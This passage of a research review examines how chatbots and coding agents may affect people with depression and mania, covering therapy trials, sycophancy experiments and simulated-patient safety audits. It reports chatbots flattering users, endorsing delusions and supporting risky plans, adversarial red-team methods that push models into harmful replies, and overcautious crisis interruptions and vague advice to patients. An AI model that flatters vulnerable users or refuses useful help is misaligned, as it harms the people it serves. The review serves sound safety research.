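The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that a team at Dartmouth College trained on expert-written dialogues between therapists and patients. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned some to use Therabot immediately and the others to a waiting list. The app prompted users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four.

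Symptoms of all three conditions had fallen further among Therabot users than among people on the waiting list at both four and eight weeks. Depressive symptoms fell by 51% on average among Therabot users, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). That figure compares users with their own starting scores, so it includes any improvement that would have happened without Therabot, and people often join trials when they feel at their worst. People on a waiting list also don't get the attention or hope that a treatment can provide. Heinz and colleagues want the next trial to compare Therabot with another active treatment.

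The trial tested Therabot with clinicians monitoring its replies. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reports that they contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and stepped in another 13 times to correct something Therabot had written, such as medical advice. If about half of the 210 participants had the chatbot, clinicians intervened roughly once for every four users. The Dartmouth researchers warn that generative chatbots can be dangerous in a crisis without this kind of oversight.

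Therabot users also spent far less time with the chatbot than the people in the case reports and lawsuits spent with ChatGPT. On average, they sent 260 messages and used Therabot for about six hours in total.

The Therabot trial excluded anyone receiving treatment for bipolar I or II, active psychosis or active suicidality, according to its registration, reproduced in Veeva's *Chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*. The benefit for depression therefore doesn't show whether Therabot is safe in mania. Some people with undiagnosed bipolar disorder may still have joined, since the rule covers only those in treatment.

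The start of a hypomanic episode can look like recovery on a depression questionnaire, because the person's mood lifts, their energy and interest return, and their score falls. A trial of any chatbot for depression therefore needs a separate mania scale to tell the two apart.

### Other trials for depression

Later evidence suggests a smaller benefit than Therabot's. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative chatbots. The chatbots reduced depressive symptoms by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.41), or a little over one point on a 27-point questionnaire. The interval included zero when the researchers calculated it with a stricter method. They judged 14 of the trials to be at high risk of bias and only two at low risk. Few trials followed people for more than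 three months, and most reported very little about safety.

Reviews that include other kinds of chatbots find larger average effects. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten studies with 1,301 participants and found a reduction of 0.40 standard deviations. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* found a reduction of 0.43 in adolescents and young adults, but the most reliable benefit came from chatbots that choose among prepared replies. The estimate for generative chatbots alone was too imprecise to show whether they had any effect. The benefit may therefore come from the exercises and advice, which a much simpler program can also deliver.

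Results also vary widely between trials. In *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, a review of 11 trials with 2,220 people, symptoms fell by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, but the uncertainty around that average ranged from a large benefit to a slight worsening. For a new trial in a similar setting, the review estimates an even wider range, from an improvement of 1.50 standard deviations to a worsening of 0.58.

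Some of the more informative trials of 2026 compared a chatbot with a stronger alternative than a waiting list. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessments alone. With so few people in each group, this pilot study could easily miss a modest difference between the two chatbots. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a trial in distressed university students, who were less anxious after 12 weeks with a conversational AI platform than after face-to-face group therapy. But *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that access to a generative chatbot made no difference to depression or anxiety among new and expectant mothers over a year.

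None of these three trials was designed to study people with bipolar disorder, so they cannot establish that a chatbot is safe in mania, whatever their exclusion rules. A registered trial of 204 people in therapy has a stricter exclusion rule than Therabot's. One group is asked to use a chatbot like ChatGPT alongside therapy, and the other to continue therapy as usual. According to Veeva's *Therapy and tech study*, the trial excludes anyone who has ever been diagnosed with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia, or hospitalized for suicidality. Such rules protect participants, but they also leave doctors with no evidence from these trials when a patient with bipolar depression asks whether to use a chatbot, even though that patient can use ChatGPT at home without any screening.

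### Four weeks of ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, studied ordinary chatbot use instead of treatment. The team, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose. The study had nine groups, none of them without a chatbot.

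In the clearest randomised result, people averaged 4.35 minutes of use a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Listening takes longer than reading, which may explain part of the gap between text and voice. Comparing the two voices is fairer, and the more expressive, engaging voice added about 36 seconds a day.

The effects on wellbeing were tiny. For the same amount of use, people assigned either voice version of the chatbot ended the study slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than people assigned the text version, by between 0.03 and 0.11 points on four- and five-point scales. People who were given personal topics to discuss were slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own topics. These comparisons adjust for time spent with the chatbot, which was affected by the version people were assigned, so they lose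 some of the protection against bias that random assignment provides.

Across the whole sample, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly. The study had no chatbot-free group, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT contributed to either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

The study also found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. Although the trial was randomised, this is a correlation like those in the surveys, because participants chose how long to talk. Lonely people may well have talked for longer. Researchers would have to assign time limits at random to find out whether long use causes harm.

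The experiment's four outcomes did not include depression or mania, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. An experiment with so little use cannot rule out harm from the night-long sessions described in some case reports.

### Experiments on flattery

Sycophancy is easier to study in a short experiment, because researchers can instruct a model to agree or disagree. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments on political topics, with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans had a short discussion about gun control with GPT-4o. The model affirmed their views, challenged them or had no special instructions. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs.

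The agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points (Iyer, 2025, *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*). The disagreeable chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 points. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity, perhaps because models are more even-handed about gun control than about a user's own business idea.

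These are small shifts after one brief conversation. Two other findings are more relevant to mania. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbots rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, a mild version of the inflated self-esteem that is a symptom of mania. They also considered those chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

The third experiment separated facts from validation. Some chatbots gave people facts on one side of the issue, while others agreed or disagreed without giving any facts. One-sided facts contributed most to making attitudes more extreme, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. Removing an agent's compliments might therefore solve only part of the problem. A hypomanic user who asks for evidence that their start-up will succeed could be convinced just as strongly by a plain list of favourable market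 figures as by compliments.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that a chatbot's praise for an idea contains no information about whether the idea is right if the chatbot would also have praised the opposite idea. A user who treats the praise as evidence becomes more confident without getting any closer to the truth.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on conflicts between people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a model over eight turns. The table gives the difference the sycophantic version made, in points on a seven-point scale.

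| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The live chat is the most realistic of the three and produced the smallest effects, though one point on a seven-point scale is still a lot for a single conversation. Participants' behaviour changed as well as their ratings. When they wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had seen criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had seen agreement.

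Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people humbler rather than flattery making them more certain. They had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. A coding agent that carries out a plan without comment may also seem to endorse it.

Neither a warm, human-like style nor telling people that the reply came from an AI changed the effect on their judgement. Making an agent less friendly would therefore probably not help much if it kept endorsing the same plans. By the same reasoning, an agent could stay warm with a distressed user and still decline to agree with them.

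People nevertheless preferred the sycophantic models. They rated the replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and, in the live chat, said they were 13% more likely to return. These experiments support what Sharma and colleagues saw in users' thumbs-up ratings. They also show that the flattery caused the preference, because the researchers chose at random who received it.

### From volunteers to hypomania

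The volunteers in these experiments were members of the general public. Some may have been hypomanic, but the researchers did not try to identify them. The researchers measured opinions, intentions and a few written messages, but did not track participants' sleep or spending afterwards.

The effect of flattery could be stronger in hypomania. People in that state may be drawn too strongly to signs of reward, as Zou and colleagues argue, and they have more plans for a chatbot to endorse. They can also hold many such conversations in one night, while Rathje's and Cheng's participants had one. But the effect could also be weaker, because someone already certain that their idea will change the world has little room to become surer and may hardly read the replies. The experiments make it plausible that flattery strengthens a hypomanic user's convictions, but they give no estimate of how much.

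These experiments give even less support to the idea that flattery prolongs or deepens a mood episode. Certainty about gun control is an opinion, but mania also involves sleep and energy, and no experiment has shown that a chatbot's praise alters either. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), a broader review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots, published in August 2026, concluded that the impact of sycophancy on users was still unclear.

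Of these results, Cheng and colleagues' probably apply best to users in mood episodes, because mania often sets people against their families. A manic user whose wife has hidden the credit cards may ask a chatbot whether she is being controlling. If it agrees that she is, he has more reason to ignore the person most likely to notice that he is ill. This can harm him even if the chatbot doesn't affect his mood.

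The same endorsement may be accurate when the user is depressed. Online readers judged the participants in the imagined conflicts to be at fault, but depressed people often blame themselves for things they did not do, so telling them they did nothing wrong may correct a mistake. An agent has to judge the facts of the case, and the experiments do not show how well it can do this when a depressed user gives a distorted account.

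Rathje and colleagues' disagreeable chatbot made healthy people less certain, but they thought it was biased. It would be rash to conclude that an agent should challenge manic users in the same way, because they can switch to another model and an argument may agitate them further.

### What researchers can ethically test

The most direct experiment would randomly assign manic patients to a flattering chatbot or a neutral one, but it would be unethical. Researchers would be trying to make a serious illness worse, with no expected benefit to the patient, and they could not undo the result. A manic person can lose their savings or their marriage in a week, and the episode would not end when the experiment did. Many manic patients also lack the capacity to give valid consent.

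Doctors ran sleep-deprivation studies that carried a risk of mania, but they had good reason to expect that a night awake would relieve the patients' depression. Flattering manic patients offers them no comparable benefit. Even with ordinary volunteers, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) chose fairly minor conflicts to limit distress, according to an earlier version of their paper.

A trial of a safer default avoids most of these objections. Researchers could recruit people with bipolar disorder while they are well and randomly give half of them a version of their usual agent that praises less and is slower to help with drastic plans. The others would keep their usual agent, so the trial would make nobody's chatbot worse. Each participant could agree in advance on whom the researchers should call if the participant seemed to be getting ill. It would be unethical to leave the control group with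 the ordinary product if researchers were sure it caused mania, but the present evidence is too weak to show that.

The main difficulty is the number of participants a trial would need. If 20% of the control group became manic or hypomanic during the trial and the safer version cut this to 15%, researchers would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Measuring weekly symptom scores instead would require fewer people but provide less evidence about full episodes.

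Reducing night-time use is easier to test, because sleep can change within days and a wearable device can measure it. Researchers could also randomise nights instead of people, so that each participant served as their own comparison. On some nights the agent would suggest stopping at eleven, or answer more slowly after midnight, and on others it would behave as usual. If people merely moved to another chatbot or watched television, their sleep would not improve, and the developer would learn that the restriction didn't work. If they slept longer, a larger trial could test whether they also had fewer manic symptoms.

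Researchers could also run short laboratory sessions in which people with bipolar disorder who are currently well receive either warm praise or plain feedback on a small task, then measure their energy and confidence for the next day or two. A rise after praise would support the reward theory. Finding no rise would not show that praise is safe in hypomania, because people with bipolar disorder may respond normally to reward between episodes.

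Companies could study how their models affect manic users without exposing anyone to additional risk. When a developer releases a new model to a random share of its users first, some of those users will be manic, so the developer is in effect already running part of an experiment that an ethics committee would forbid. It could compare users of the new and old models for all-night sessions and signs of crisis. The logs would not record lost jobs or savings unless users mentioned them, but they would show whether the more agreeable of the two models kept people up later.

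## How models respond to simulated users in mood episodes

Testing a flattering chatbot on manic patients would be unethical, but researchers can have a language model play the patient. The simulated user might write that it hasn't slept for three nights and is about to bet its savings on a start-up. Researchers can also run hundreds of these conversations with many chatbots under the same conditions, whereas Østergaard's role play was one conversation with one chatbot. The results are direct evidence of what chatbots write to people who seem manic or depressed, but only indirect evidence of how the replies would affect them.

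### How SIM-VAIL works

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, a five-step test that is probably the most detailed to include mania.

1. Three psychiatrists wrote 30 user profiles by combining five conditions (depression, mania, psychosis, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a belief.
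2. A language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, played each user. Its instructions were to stay in character, hide its aim and steer the chatbot towards an unsafe reply, without asking for methods of self-harm, violence or crime.
3. Each simulated user talked to nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. A conversation lasted at most ten turns, each consisting of a message and a reply, and ended sooner if the model playing the user judged that the chatbot had failed.
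4. The researchers ran every combination three times, which produced 810 conversations (30 × 9 × 3) with 6,329 turns.
5. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions. These included overall concerning behaviour, sycophancy, support for risky actions and playing down symptoms. Sonnet 4.5 scored the individual turns.

The manic and depressed users had the same six aims but pursued them very differently.

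| Aim | Manic user | Depressed user |
|---|---|---|
| Have a belief confirmed | Operates on a higher level than other people, with big ideas that are bound to succeed | Is a burden to others and will never get better |
| Get support for a risky act | Wants to change career suddenly, make large financial bets or work without sleep | Wants to give up on work, relationships and self-care |
| Justify avoidance | Feels too good to need sleep, medication or monitoring | Cancels plans and skips therapy because everything is overwhelming |
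| Depend on the chatbot | Wants an excited partner for ambitious projects | Describes the chatbot as the only one who listens |
| Play down symptoms | Insists that worried friends or clinicians are mistaking passion for mania | Calls suicidal or self-neglecting thoughts ordinary stress |
| Glorify the state | Treats sleeplessness and risk-taking as signs of genius | Treats suffering as a sign of depth |

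These profiles cover much of what patients in the case reports wrote to chatbots. They are also fairly easy to recognise. Someone who tells a chatbot they want to stop sleeping and bet heavily shows much clearer signs of an episode than a hypomanic person who asks for help with a plausible business plan.

### Which users drew the worst replies

Chatbots behaved most concerningly with simulated users who were psychotic or manic, less so with those who were depressed or insecurely attached, and most safely with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. The safety of replies also varied with the user's aim. Replies were worst when users glorified their state, tried to depend on the chatbot or wanted support for something risky, and safest when they mainly wanted reassurance.

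The kind of harm differed somewhat between mood states. Bad replies to depressed users tended to encourage dependence and avoidance, while those to manic and psychotic users tended to involve harm to other people and stigmatising language. But this contrast explained only 8.5% of the variation in scores. A general difference between good and bad replies explained 62.4%, so a chatbot that did badly in one way usually did badly in others too. The harms were generally milder with depressed users, but chatbots were more likely to go along with self-harm when those users glorified their suffering.

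Replies also got worse as conversations went on, and they worsened faster in mania and psychosis than in depression. Part of the decline comes from the study's design, since the simulated users were told to keep looking for a weak point. But the depressed users had the same instructions, so these don't explain the faster decline in mania. A manic user's plans may grow with each message while the chatbot keeps treating the latest version as its task. Or the manic profiles may have contained riskier material, which gave the chatbot more opportunities to go wrong.

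### Differences between chatbots

Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 for concerning behaviour, almost the lowest possible score. GPT-5 was next best at 3.02, and Grok 4 was the worst. Newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except at xAI, which makes Grok. The two Grok models did nearly as well as the others with obsessive-compulsive users but far worse with manic ones. A developer who tested a chatbot only on anxiety or general distress could therefore miss a serious problem with mania.

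Sonnet 4.5's nearly perfect score should be treated with some caution, because the simulated user was also Sonnet 4.5 and the judge was another Anthropic model, Opus 4.5. When the researchers used GPT-5 as both user and judge, Sonnet 4.5's average rose to 1.9. They conclude that it was still the safest, but they compare this average with scores from the original Anthropic user and judge. A fair ranking would require rerunning all nine chatbots with GPT-5. The simulated user probably matters more here than the judge, since a second judge, GPT-5.2, rated the 810 conversations much as Opus 4.5 had (r = 0.91).

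### How far clinicians agreed

To check the judge, Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 doctors to rate 375 exchanges, each consisting of one user message and the chatbot's reply. The doctors did not know which chatbot or condition each exchange came from. Their ratings correlated moderately with the judge model's (r = 0.49), and slightly less with each other's (r = 0.41). The judge is therefore about as reliable as another doctor, but that is a low standard because doctors often disagree about which replies are dangerous. Most of the doctors did not give a specialty, and none of those who did was a psychiatrist. Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist, scored a third of the conversations and agreed with the judge much more closely (0.73), but he had also helped design the test.

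The doctors thought that 80% of the simulated users' messages were broadly plausible or seemed genuine and only 1% were clearly artificial, but they saw one exchange at a time. A model can more easily write one convincing manic message than sustain a convincing manic episode over ten turns, with its irritability, sudden changes of subject and loss of patience.

The researchers also simulated a healthy adult with the same six aims. Chatbots scored significantly lower for concerning behaviour in these conversations. This may mean that they responded differently to healthy users, or that they failed to adapt to ill users and only the ill users were at risk. Both explanations are possible because the judge assessed whether a reply was safe for the person who received it. If a chatbot encouraged a healthy user and a manic user to start a business in the same words, the judge could still score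 the manic user's conversation as more concerning.

### Vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops

SIM-VAIL was built to test the theory it is named after, the "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop". In such a loop, a chatbot responds in a way that would normally be helpful but strengthens the process that keeps this particular user ill. For example, it might share a manic user's excitement about a plan. If a depressed user cancels dinner with a friend, the chatbot might agree that they need rest, and the user then sees even less of other people.

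Dohnány and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a user and a chatbot push each other towards a belief. The newer theory, which shares a senior author, Matthew Nour, with that paper, adds that the same reply can be good for one person and bad for another. If this is right, a filter that checks single replies for dangerous content will miss most of the harm, because "you deserve a rest" and "what a great idea" are harmless on their own. The chatbot has to consider who is asking and what has already happened in the conversation.

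Two further experiments tested parts of the loop, starting from the first reply in each conversation that scored at least 7 for concerning behaviour. In one, the researchers replaced that reply with a calmer version and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was safer, and over the following five turns its scores stayed about 0.4 points lower than in an unchanged copy of the conversation, with no clear sign of the difference fading. In the other, they instead rewrote the user's preceding message to put less pressure on the chatbot. This had a much clearer effect on the reply, which supports the idea that a chatbot's behaviour depends heavily on how the user writes.

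A single early correction might therefore be worth making, but 0.4 points on a ten-point scale is a small improvement. That figure may also overstate the benefit, because the simulated user may have gone along with the calmer reply more readily than a manic person would. A real person might argue or open a different chatbot.

The experiments also didn't test whether the chatbot's replies made the user more manic or more depressed. The judge scored only what the chatbot wrote. The user was a language model instructed to seem ill, so even measuring its mood would not have shown how the replies affect a person. SIM-VAIL is good evidence that chatbots give worse replies to manic users as a conversation goes on, but it is still a hypothesis that these replies amplify mania.

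### Longer conversations

Ten turns is very short compared with the thousands of messages in some case reports. Two studies gave models much longer histories. Both concern delusions, though each includes some manic features. The research covered here includes no comparable study of mania.

In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, by Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), a researcher held a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 while playing Lee, a fictional user who is depressed, withdrawn and feels detached from reality. Lee gradually comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. His mood becomes unstable and he grows grandiose, eventually believing that he can edit reality like a system administrator. With his mix of despair and grandiosity, he roughly resembles someone in a mixed state, although the researchers did not design him to represent one.

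They then tested five models on new messages from Lee, each preceded by none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all 116. They presented the chatbot's turns as the model's own. Lee proposed stopping his psychiatric medication in one message and cutting off his family in another. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky and for safe behaviour.

| Model | Risky behaviour | Safe behaviour |
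|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

A longer history widened the gap between the models. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history, and Gemini's also rose. Claude and GPT-5.2 gave safer replies with the full history than with none. They often used their established relationship with Lee to help him, for example by admitting that earlier replies had misled him, so that the change of direction would not feel like a betrayal.

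The medication message is the most relevant to bipolar disorder, because Lee was taking mood stabilisers. After the full history, GPT-4o told him to consult his prescriber. But it also accepted his claim that the drugs dulled his perception of the simulation, and suggested he log what came through without them. A safety test that checked only the practical advice might pass this reply, as with the London patient's transcript.

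These findings come from one invented conversation, and the researchers collected only one reply for most combinations of model, history and message. They repeated two combinations five times, and the models' positions mostly stayed the same.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people, taken from the logs of reported harm that the team had analysed earlier. The researchers selected 589 stretches of up to 20 messages. At each user message, they showed a model the real conversation up to that point and had it write the next reply. They then discarded that reply and continued with the real conversation, so the user never responded to the new model. GPT-5.1 judged whether each reply showed a particular behaviour. The percentages below are for three of the 16 behaviours.

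| Model | Attributed great importance to the user or their ideas | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7% | 1.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.3% | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.3% | 32.1% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o | 45.1% | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 49.1% | 62.3% | 37.4% |
| Chatbots in the original chats | 81.8% | 85.4% | 28.0% |

The first column is the most relevant to mania because it measures whether a model feeds grandiosity. None of the 16 behaviours concerns sleep, energy or reckless plans, so a model could do well on the test and still help a manic user spend their savings. The self-harm figures come from only six people's chats, and some of the replies may not have needed to mention self-harm. The percentages in the first two columns are far higher than they would be in everyday use because the researchers chose stretches of conversation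 in which the original chatbot had behaved this way.

When Moore and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 another 350 messages of earlier conversation, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Each additional 100 messages also raised the rate of delusion-related behaviour by about four percentage points. The added messages had no clear effect on sycophancy, the category that includes grandiose praise. Long conversations with this model may therefore be more dangerous for suicidal users than for users who want grandiose praise.

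This seems to conflict with the finding that GPT-5.2 became safer as the history grew. Both the models and the histories differ. Lee's story becomes more alarming as it goes on, so each turn adds evidence of illness that a careful model can use. Real conversations change topic, and the message that should have caused concern may be hundreds of messages back. A hypomanic user's conversation would probably look more like the real chats, with two or three remarks about sleep scattered through a lot of ordinary, productive work.

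### Apps and programming interfaces

Researchers usually test models through an API, which lets software send messages to a model directly. Most people instead use an app or website, where the company may add standing instructions, filters and memories of earlier chats. SIM-VAIL, DelusionEval and the study of Lee all used APIs.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compares how GPT-4o and GPT-5 respond on the ChatGPT website and through the API. The study used 14 opening messages about conspiracies, pseudoscience, and mania or psychosis, including delusions of grandeur. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. Research assistants copied its messages by hand into the website, and the team ran the same scenarios through the API, for a total of 56 conversations. Two people graded each reply for harmful behaviour, such as sycophancy and escalation,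 and for protective behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

GPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 was somewhat worse on the website, but the gap was smaller. The pattern was consistent across kinds of opening message. Researchers therefore can't correct API results by assuming that the website is always a little safer.

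The audit also found that a test's results can go out of date within weeks. In August 2025, the API version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. In October, under the same name, it showed roughly the reverse. OpenAI may have changed the model between the tests, but outsiders could not see what, if anything, had changed.

On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often. GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, with a peak at the fourth turn, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation continued. GPT-5's timing seems better suited to mania, because a user's first message may only be cheerful and signs of illness may appear later. Even so, GPT-5 averaged nearly one sycophantic remark per reply there.

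The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations for each version and the graders agreed only moderately, but the comparison is still a strong reason to test the whole product. DelusionEval also supports this. When Moore and colleagues replayed the chats through the API, GPT-4o showed delusion-related behaviour in 50.3% of replies, compared with 86.2% of the original replies, most of which had also come from GPT-4o. They expected a fall because they had chosen the worst parts of the original chats, but they think missing features such as memory may also have contributed.

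### When cautious replies fail patients

All these tests mainly measure whether chatbots agree too much. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) examines the opposite problem, in which a model interrupts something useful with reassurance or a crisis message. The study tested four models on two forms of therapy and used three other models to judge the replies.

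The first was prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which patients deliberately relive a traumatic memory until they learn they can bear it. The researchers took 250 moments from synthetic therapy sessions and had each model write the therapist's next reply. The models nearly always acknowledged the patient's distress. But three of the four often told patients to breathe slowly, notice the room around them or call a crisis line, which interrupts the treatment. One model sometimes treated the memory as a present emergency. For example, it told a patient who was recalling a hostage-taking to follow police instructions.

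Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.90 out of 1 for therapeutically appropriate replies in the 175 scenarios at the second-highest level of risk. The other three models scored between 0.48 and 0.62. The paper's most striking scores, between 0.22 and 0.33, come from only six scenarios at the highest level of risk. The paper also gives two different scores for Sonnet 4.6 at that level, 0.72 and 0.33.

The second therapy, cognitive restructuring, is more relevant to depression. It is a part of cognitive behavioural therapy in which a person learns to question a distorted thought and find a more balanced one. All four models did well on 146 ordinary exercises. The researchers then added a line about thoughts of self-harm to 29 exercises on everyday subjects such as housework. Sonnet 4.6 usually still completed the exercise but often added a check on the person's safety, and its score for avoiding such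 interruptions fell from 0.99 to 0.61. The completion score of GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model, fell from 92% to 71%. The other two models' scores barely changed.

BN and colleagues count Sonnet 4.6's safety checks as a failure, which is hard to accept outside a supervised session. If someone mentions thoughts of hurting themselves, a good clinician would ask about them. The two models that continued the exercise without raising the subject are rated "robust" in this study, but they could be more dangerous for a depressed person who is alone. The title also overstates the evidence. The researchers did not compare models before and after safety training, so the poor replies may simply reflect a lack of knowledge about the rules of exposure therapy.

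More broadly, they still have a good point that a standard crisis message can cut off a depressed user who is finally examining the thought "I ruin everything." Examining that thought may be exactly what would help. A reply can check on the user's safety and still continue the exercise, as Sonnet 4.6's often did.

Models can also be too cautious by giving vague advice. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) asked 41 models for treatment recommendations in 19 invented cases, including major depression and bipolar I between episodes. The models received each case in three versions, written as if by a clinician, a relative and the patient. Many answered clinicians as a colleague would, but gave patients and relatives simpler, more hedged advice. Some of this difference may be reasonable. In the depression case, the clinician's version names the diagnosis, while the patient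 only describes feeling low, so the model has less information. But a patient with a known diagnosis who asks an informed question about lithium would miss useful information if the model answered vaguely just because they were not a doctor.

Neither study tested for excessive caution in mania, which matters to anyone training a model to do well on SIM-VAIL. A chatbot that told every energetic user to slow down and see a doctor would probably be rated as showing very little concerning behaviour with manic users. But it would hold back healthy users and people recovering from depression. A fairer test would pair each manic user with a happy one who has the same plan but normal sleep and no change in spending. It would penalise the chatbot for being too cautious with the happy user as well as for not being cautious enough with the manic one.

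### Hostile tests, older models and missing outcomes

Simulated users in these tests are often much more determined than real ones. In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) had a model play therapy clients and revise its approach up to five times until the chatbot wrote something harmful. A response counted as harmful if its severity was at least 2 out of 5. The approach succeeded between 91.4% and 99.7% of the time across the eight models tested. Most models could be led almost every time into encouraging dependence, and also into treating normal emotions as a disorder. Success rates this high mostly reflect how hard the tester tried. The test is useful for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary depressed user would encounter them.

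SIM-VAIL's simulated users were less relentless, but they too were trying to make the chatbot fail. A manic person usually wants something else, such as a website, a pitch or an answer, and may never ask whether their state is a gift. Real users could therefore get fewer bad replies than the simulated ones did. But they could also get more, because a chatbot that recognises mania in an obvious speech may miss hypomania in a request for a spreadsheet.

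SIM-VAIL's nine chatbots date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest models in DelusionEval from the first half of 2026. Their developers have released others since, so nobody should choose a product by these rankings. Newer models were not reliably better in every respect, so developers have to repeat the tests with every release. In DelusionEval, GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed friendship or love for users more often than the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5.

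No study here measured outcomes in people, which is the most serious gap. A score of 7 for concerning behaviour cannot be converted into lost sleep, lost savings or days in hospital. A chatbot that praises sleeplessness plausibly does more harm than one that questions it, but a manic user might ignore both, or stop using the second. Researchers could begin to test whether the scores track harm by applying SIM-VAIL's judge to real patients' chat logs and comparing its scores with the patients' sleep records.

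## What is known about coding agents and mood

The tests with simulated users all involved chatbots. The evidence on coding agents is mostly developers' own accounts, surveys, and records of when developers work. There seem to be no published studies measuring mania, hypomania or bipolar relapse in people who use coding agents, and no published case reports of a manic episode linked to one. The evidence can therefore show whether these tools create conditions that might bring on mania, such as lost sleep, but not whether they have made anyone manic.

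### What developers have described

Many of the accounts date from early 2026, when some developers had just begun to leave nearly all their programming to agents. In January the open-source developer Armin Ronacher published a blog post, *Agent Psychosis*, about his first months with Anthropic's Claude. He writes that he did not sleep and spent two months "excessively prompting the thing". He built many tools that he felt great about and then hardly used. He also describes watching someone run a tenth parallel session at 3 a.m. and say they had never been more productive, and he wonders how often he is that person.

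The technology writer Alexandra Samuel gives the most detailed account of sleep in *Second thoughts on being raptured by Claude Code*. She used to fall asleep at about ten and wake at 5:30 or 6. After she started using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, she stayed at her computer until 11:30 or midnight most nights, fell asleep as late as 1 or 2, and usually woke at 6 or 7. She told friends that it felt "a little manic". Then a day of meetings and an evening with friends kept her away from coding for most of twelve hours, and she went home and slept for ten hours.

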